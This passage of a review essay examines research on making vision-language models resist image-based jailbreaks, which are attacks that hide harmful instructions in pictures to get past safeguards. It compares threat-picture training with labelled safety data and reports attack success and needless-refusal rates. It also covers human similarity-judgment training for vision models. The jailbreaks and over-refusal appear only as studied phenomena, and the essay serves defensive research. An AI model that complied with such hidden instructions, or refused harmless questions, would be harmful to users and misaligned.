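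The idea comes from Alex Turner's suggestion that models may come to behave the way their training data portrays AI systems. That suggestion does not clearly imply more caution, because models that imitate the AI systems they read about or see could just as well become menacing when trained on pictures of menacing AI. Yang and colleagues instead expected the pictures to teach vigilance.

They tested four models on three collections of attacks that use a picture to help get a harmful request past the model's safeguards. For comparison, they also trained the models on VLGuard, Zong and colleagues' set of about 2,000 examples with explicit safety labels. They measured needless refusals on MM-Vet, a general test of visual abilities.

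| Model | Successful attacks: original | After threat pictures | After VLGuard | Harmless questions refused: after threat pictures | After VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.8% | 14.2% | 14.4% | 2.6% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.1% | 15.9% | 16.0% | 3.5% | 10.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 48.5% | 18.7% | 19.3% | 2.4% | 13.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.7% | 23.8% | 24.0% | 1.8% | 12.7% |

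On average, the threat pictures protected the models about as well as the labelled examples did and caused far fewer needless refusals. Scores on two general knowledge tests fell by less than half a point. A third method, which told the models to check pictures for harmful content, gave similar protection but made them refuse 25% to 31% of harmless questions.

### The missing control pictures

Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the threatening content of the pictures. To show this, they would need to compare against a model trained on pleasant or ordinary pictures with the same kinds of questions, but they report no such control. They did train separate models on 12 visual styles, from photographs to abstract art, and got similar results with all of them. But the pictures in every style showed threatening scenes, so this only rules out style as the cause.

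The text may also have contributed. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers from the threatening image prompts. They average 85 words each and total about 357,000 words. The researchers filtered out questions with words like "danger", but even a neutral description can include threat-related details such as warning signs.

The choice of language model also mattered. In a smaller experiment with 60 pictures, attacks that hide harmful instructions in an image succeeded 12.0% of the time when GPT-4o-mini had written the prompts and answers, and 28.8% when Gemini 3 Pro had. The researchers think GPT-4o-mini's prompts produced more consistently threatening pictures. GPT-4o-mini also wrote much shorter answers than Gemini, but GPT-5's answers were nearly as short, and attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time with that model.

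Alternatively, the models may have become less vulnerable without becoming more cautious. Thousands of examples had taught them to respond to pictures by describing them, so they might describe harmful instructions in a picture instead of following them. If so, training them to describe harmless pictures, such as holiday photographs, would also make them less vulnerable.

### More caution and a better concept of harm

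The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to look for changes in Qwen2.5-VL's internal features. One feature associated with words such as "warning", "harmful" and "refuse" became more active after training. Adding it to the original model reduced successful attacks by 18%, and removing it from the trained model increased them by 14%. This is evidence that the result came partly from caution, and not just from a habit of describing pictures.

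The feature already worked when the researchers added it to the original model, which suggests that training made the model use an existing feature more readily. This result therefore does not show that the model had acquired a better concept of harm. Ordinary image training likewise seemed to change models' willingness to refuse more than their ability to recognise harm.

The d′ measure used earlier for refusals could help show whether the models got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just became more cautious, but the researchers did not report how often the original models refused harmless questions. For Qwen3-VL, d′ after training is about 3.0. The original model would have had the same d′ if it had refused about 0.3% of the harmless questions, and a lower one if it had refused more. It might well have refused almost none, because MM-Vet mostly asks ordinary questions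 about pictures. The results are therefore compatible with either explanation. The harmful and harmless questions also came from different tests.

Yang and colleagues did not ask their models to judge anyone's actions. Asking for such judgments would be more informative, because a model with a better concept of harm should become better at judging whether a knife in a picture is part of a meal or a threat, and perhaps at recognising harms that look nothing like a dark laboratory.

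### Teaching vision models what people find similar

Developers can also train a model on human judgments that are not about morality. They can collect such judgments with a picture version of the odd-one-out task that Iaia and colleagues used with nouns. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish, but many vision models choose the cat because they rely on features such as background colour and texture.

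In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used such judgments to reorganise vision models, starting with 4.7 million human choices about pictures of 1,854 objects. Training a large model directly on so few pictures would make it memorise them and forget other skills, so the researchers trained only a small adapter on top of a frozen image encoder. This raised the encoder's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the ceiling of 66.7%. They then used the adapted encoder as a teacher model to label 10 million sets of three images, drawn from about a million new pictures.

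Other vision models learned to match the teacher's probabilities for which two pictures in a set of three belong together. The loss for each set is Σ p log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives fox and cat a probability of 0.8 and the other two pairs 0.1 each, while the student gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The loss is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.55, and it falls to zero when the probabilities match. The self-distillation that taught a model to visualise drawing programs also used a teacher, but that teacher provided no human judgments.

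The researchers tested the retrained models against new judgments from 473 people. The models had agreed with the majority 36% to 57% of the time before retraining, and agreed 66% to 69% of the time afterwards. An individual person agreed with the majority of the others only 62% of the time. The models improved most when the three pictures showed very different kinds of things. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was trained on both images and text, did substantially worse than the retrained models, so ordinary multimodal training had not produced the same organisation.

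The retrained models were also more robust. They did better on all four tests in which the training and test pictures showed different varieties of the same category, such as different breeds of dog. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that models tend to misidentify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points. When the models learned from only one example of each category, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. This is some of the best evidence that human-like representations can make a model's concepts more robust.

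This evidence is about objects, however. The new test pictures in Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues' 2024 preprint came from 717 groups of object categories, and none of the reported tests covers a value-laden category such as cruelty or fairness. Wynn and colleagues' agents learned human values more easily when their similarity judgments resembled people's, but those judgments were about actions. Learning that a fox is more like a cat than a starfish may not help a model recognize similar actions, such as reading someone's diary and repeating a secret.

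### From objects to social scenes

In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) come closer to values by applying a similar method to human interactions. They showed 245 people short videos of two people doing something together, three at a time, and asked them to choose the odd one out. They collected 49,484 choices covering 250 videos, then trained several vision models on choices about 200 of the videos and tested the models on the other 50.

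They measured how much of the variation in people's similarity judgments each model explained. For one model, V-JEPA 2.1, the share rose from 5.8% to 16.5%, where 21.3% was the most any model could explain given how consistent the human data were. A text-only model given written captions of the videos scored 13.4%. Training the same video model to match the similarities between captions raised its score to only 12.3%, so people's choices contained information that the captions did not.

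The trained models also represented valence, arousal and dominance more clearly, although no one had labelled the training videos for these. People presumably consider whether an interaction is friendly or hostile when they compare it with others, and the models learned this from their choices. But valence is not a moral verdict, for videos or for words, since two people happily planning a fraud would look positive. The participants were also mostly university students, with an average age of 19.5.

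### Comparing pictures with text

To find out what pictures contribute to value training, researchers would need to give two copies of a model the same moral information, one with pictures and one with written descriptions. No published study seems to have done exactly this. Yang and colleagues report that training on threat pictures worked better than text-only safety training or a mixture of the two, but the text-only training used different material rather than the same questions and answers without the pictures.

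They argue that safety training on text does not protect against attacks through pictures because it changes only the language model, not the visual part. But their own training on pictures also changed only the language model and kept the vision encoder frozen, so this cannot explain why the two kinds of training had different results.

An older study, *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024), found the opposite. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 to stop giving harmful answers, using either text alone or pictures with text. On one set of attacks with pictures, text training cut the success rate from 75.7% to 7.5%, and picture training cut it to 28.5%. On another set, text training cut the rate from 37.5% to 1.8%, and picture training cut it to 21.0%. The text and picture data again differed, and training on a broader set of pictures worked nearly as well as text training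 on the first set of attacks. Still, the results show that a model can apply safety training from text to requests that involve pictures.

Moral labels may transfer in the same way. Condez and colleagues describe earlier work that trained a moral classifier on the written scenarios in ETHICS and then applied it to pictures through CLIP. CLIP gives matching pictures and captions similar representations, so a classifier trained on text can also be used on pictures.

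### What the picture and the label each contribute

The clearest comparisons keep the pictures the same and change what the model learns about them. In MoralCLIP, adding moral labels made a large difference, while the pictures alone made almost none. In Garcia and Isik's study, the model learned more from human judgments about the videos than from captions. The threat-picture study is the main evidence that pictures can change a model's behaviour without value labels, but it has no control to show whether the threatening content caused the change.

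A model seems to learn which similarities matter from labels or human judgments, and what those similarities look like from pictures. Combining the two could help it recognise harm in a scene, since models often detect a hazard but still classify the scene as safe. It should work best for visible wrongs, such as one person hitting another.

Labeling a picture as showing a wrong could mislead a model if the wrong depends on ownership, consent or a promise. A model that learned to label a photograph of a woman reading her friend's diary as a betrayal would have no visual reason to judge a photograph of a woman reading her own diary differently. The caption would have to say whose diary it was, and a text-only model could learn from that caption too.
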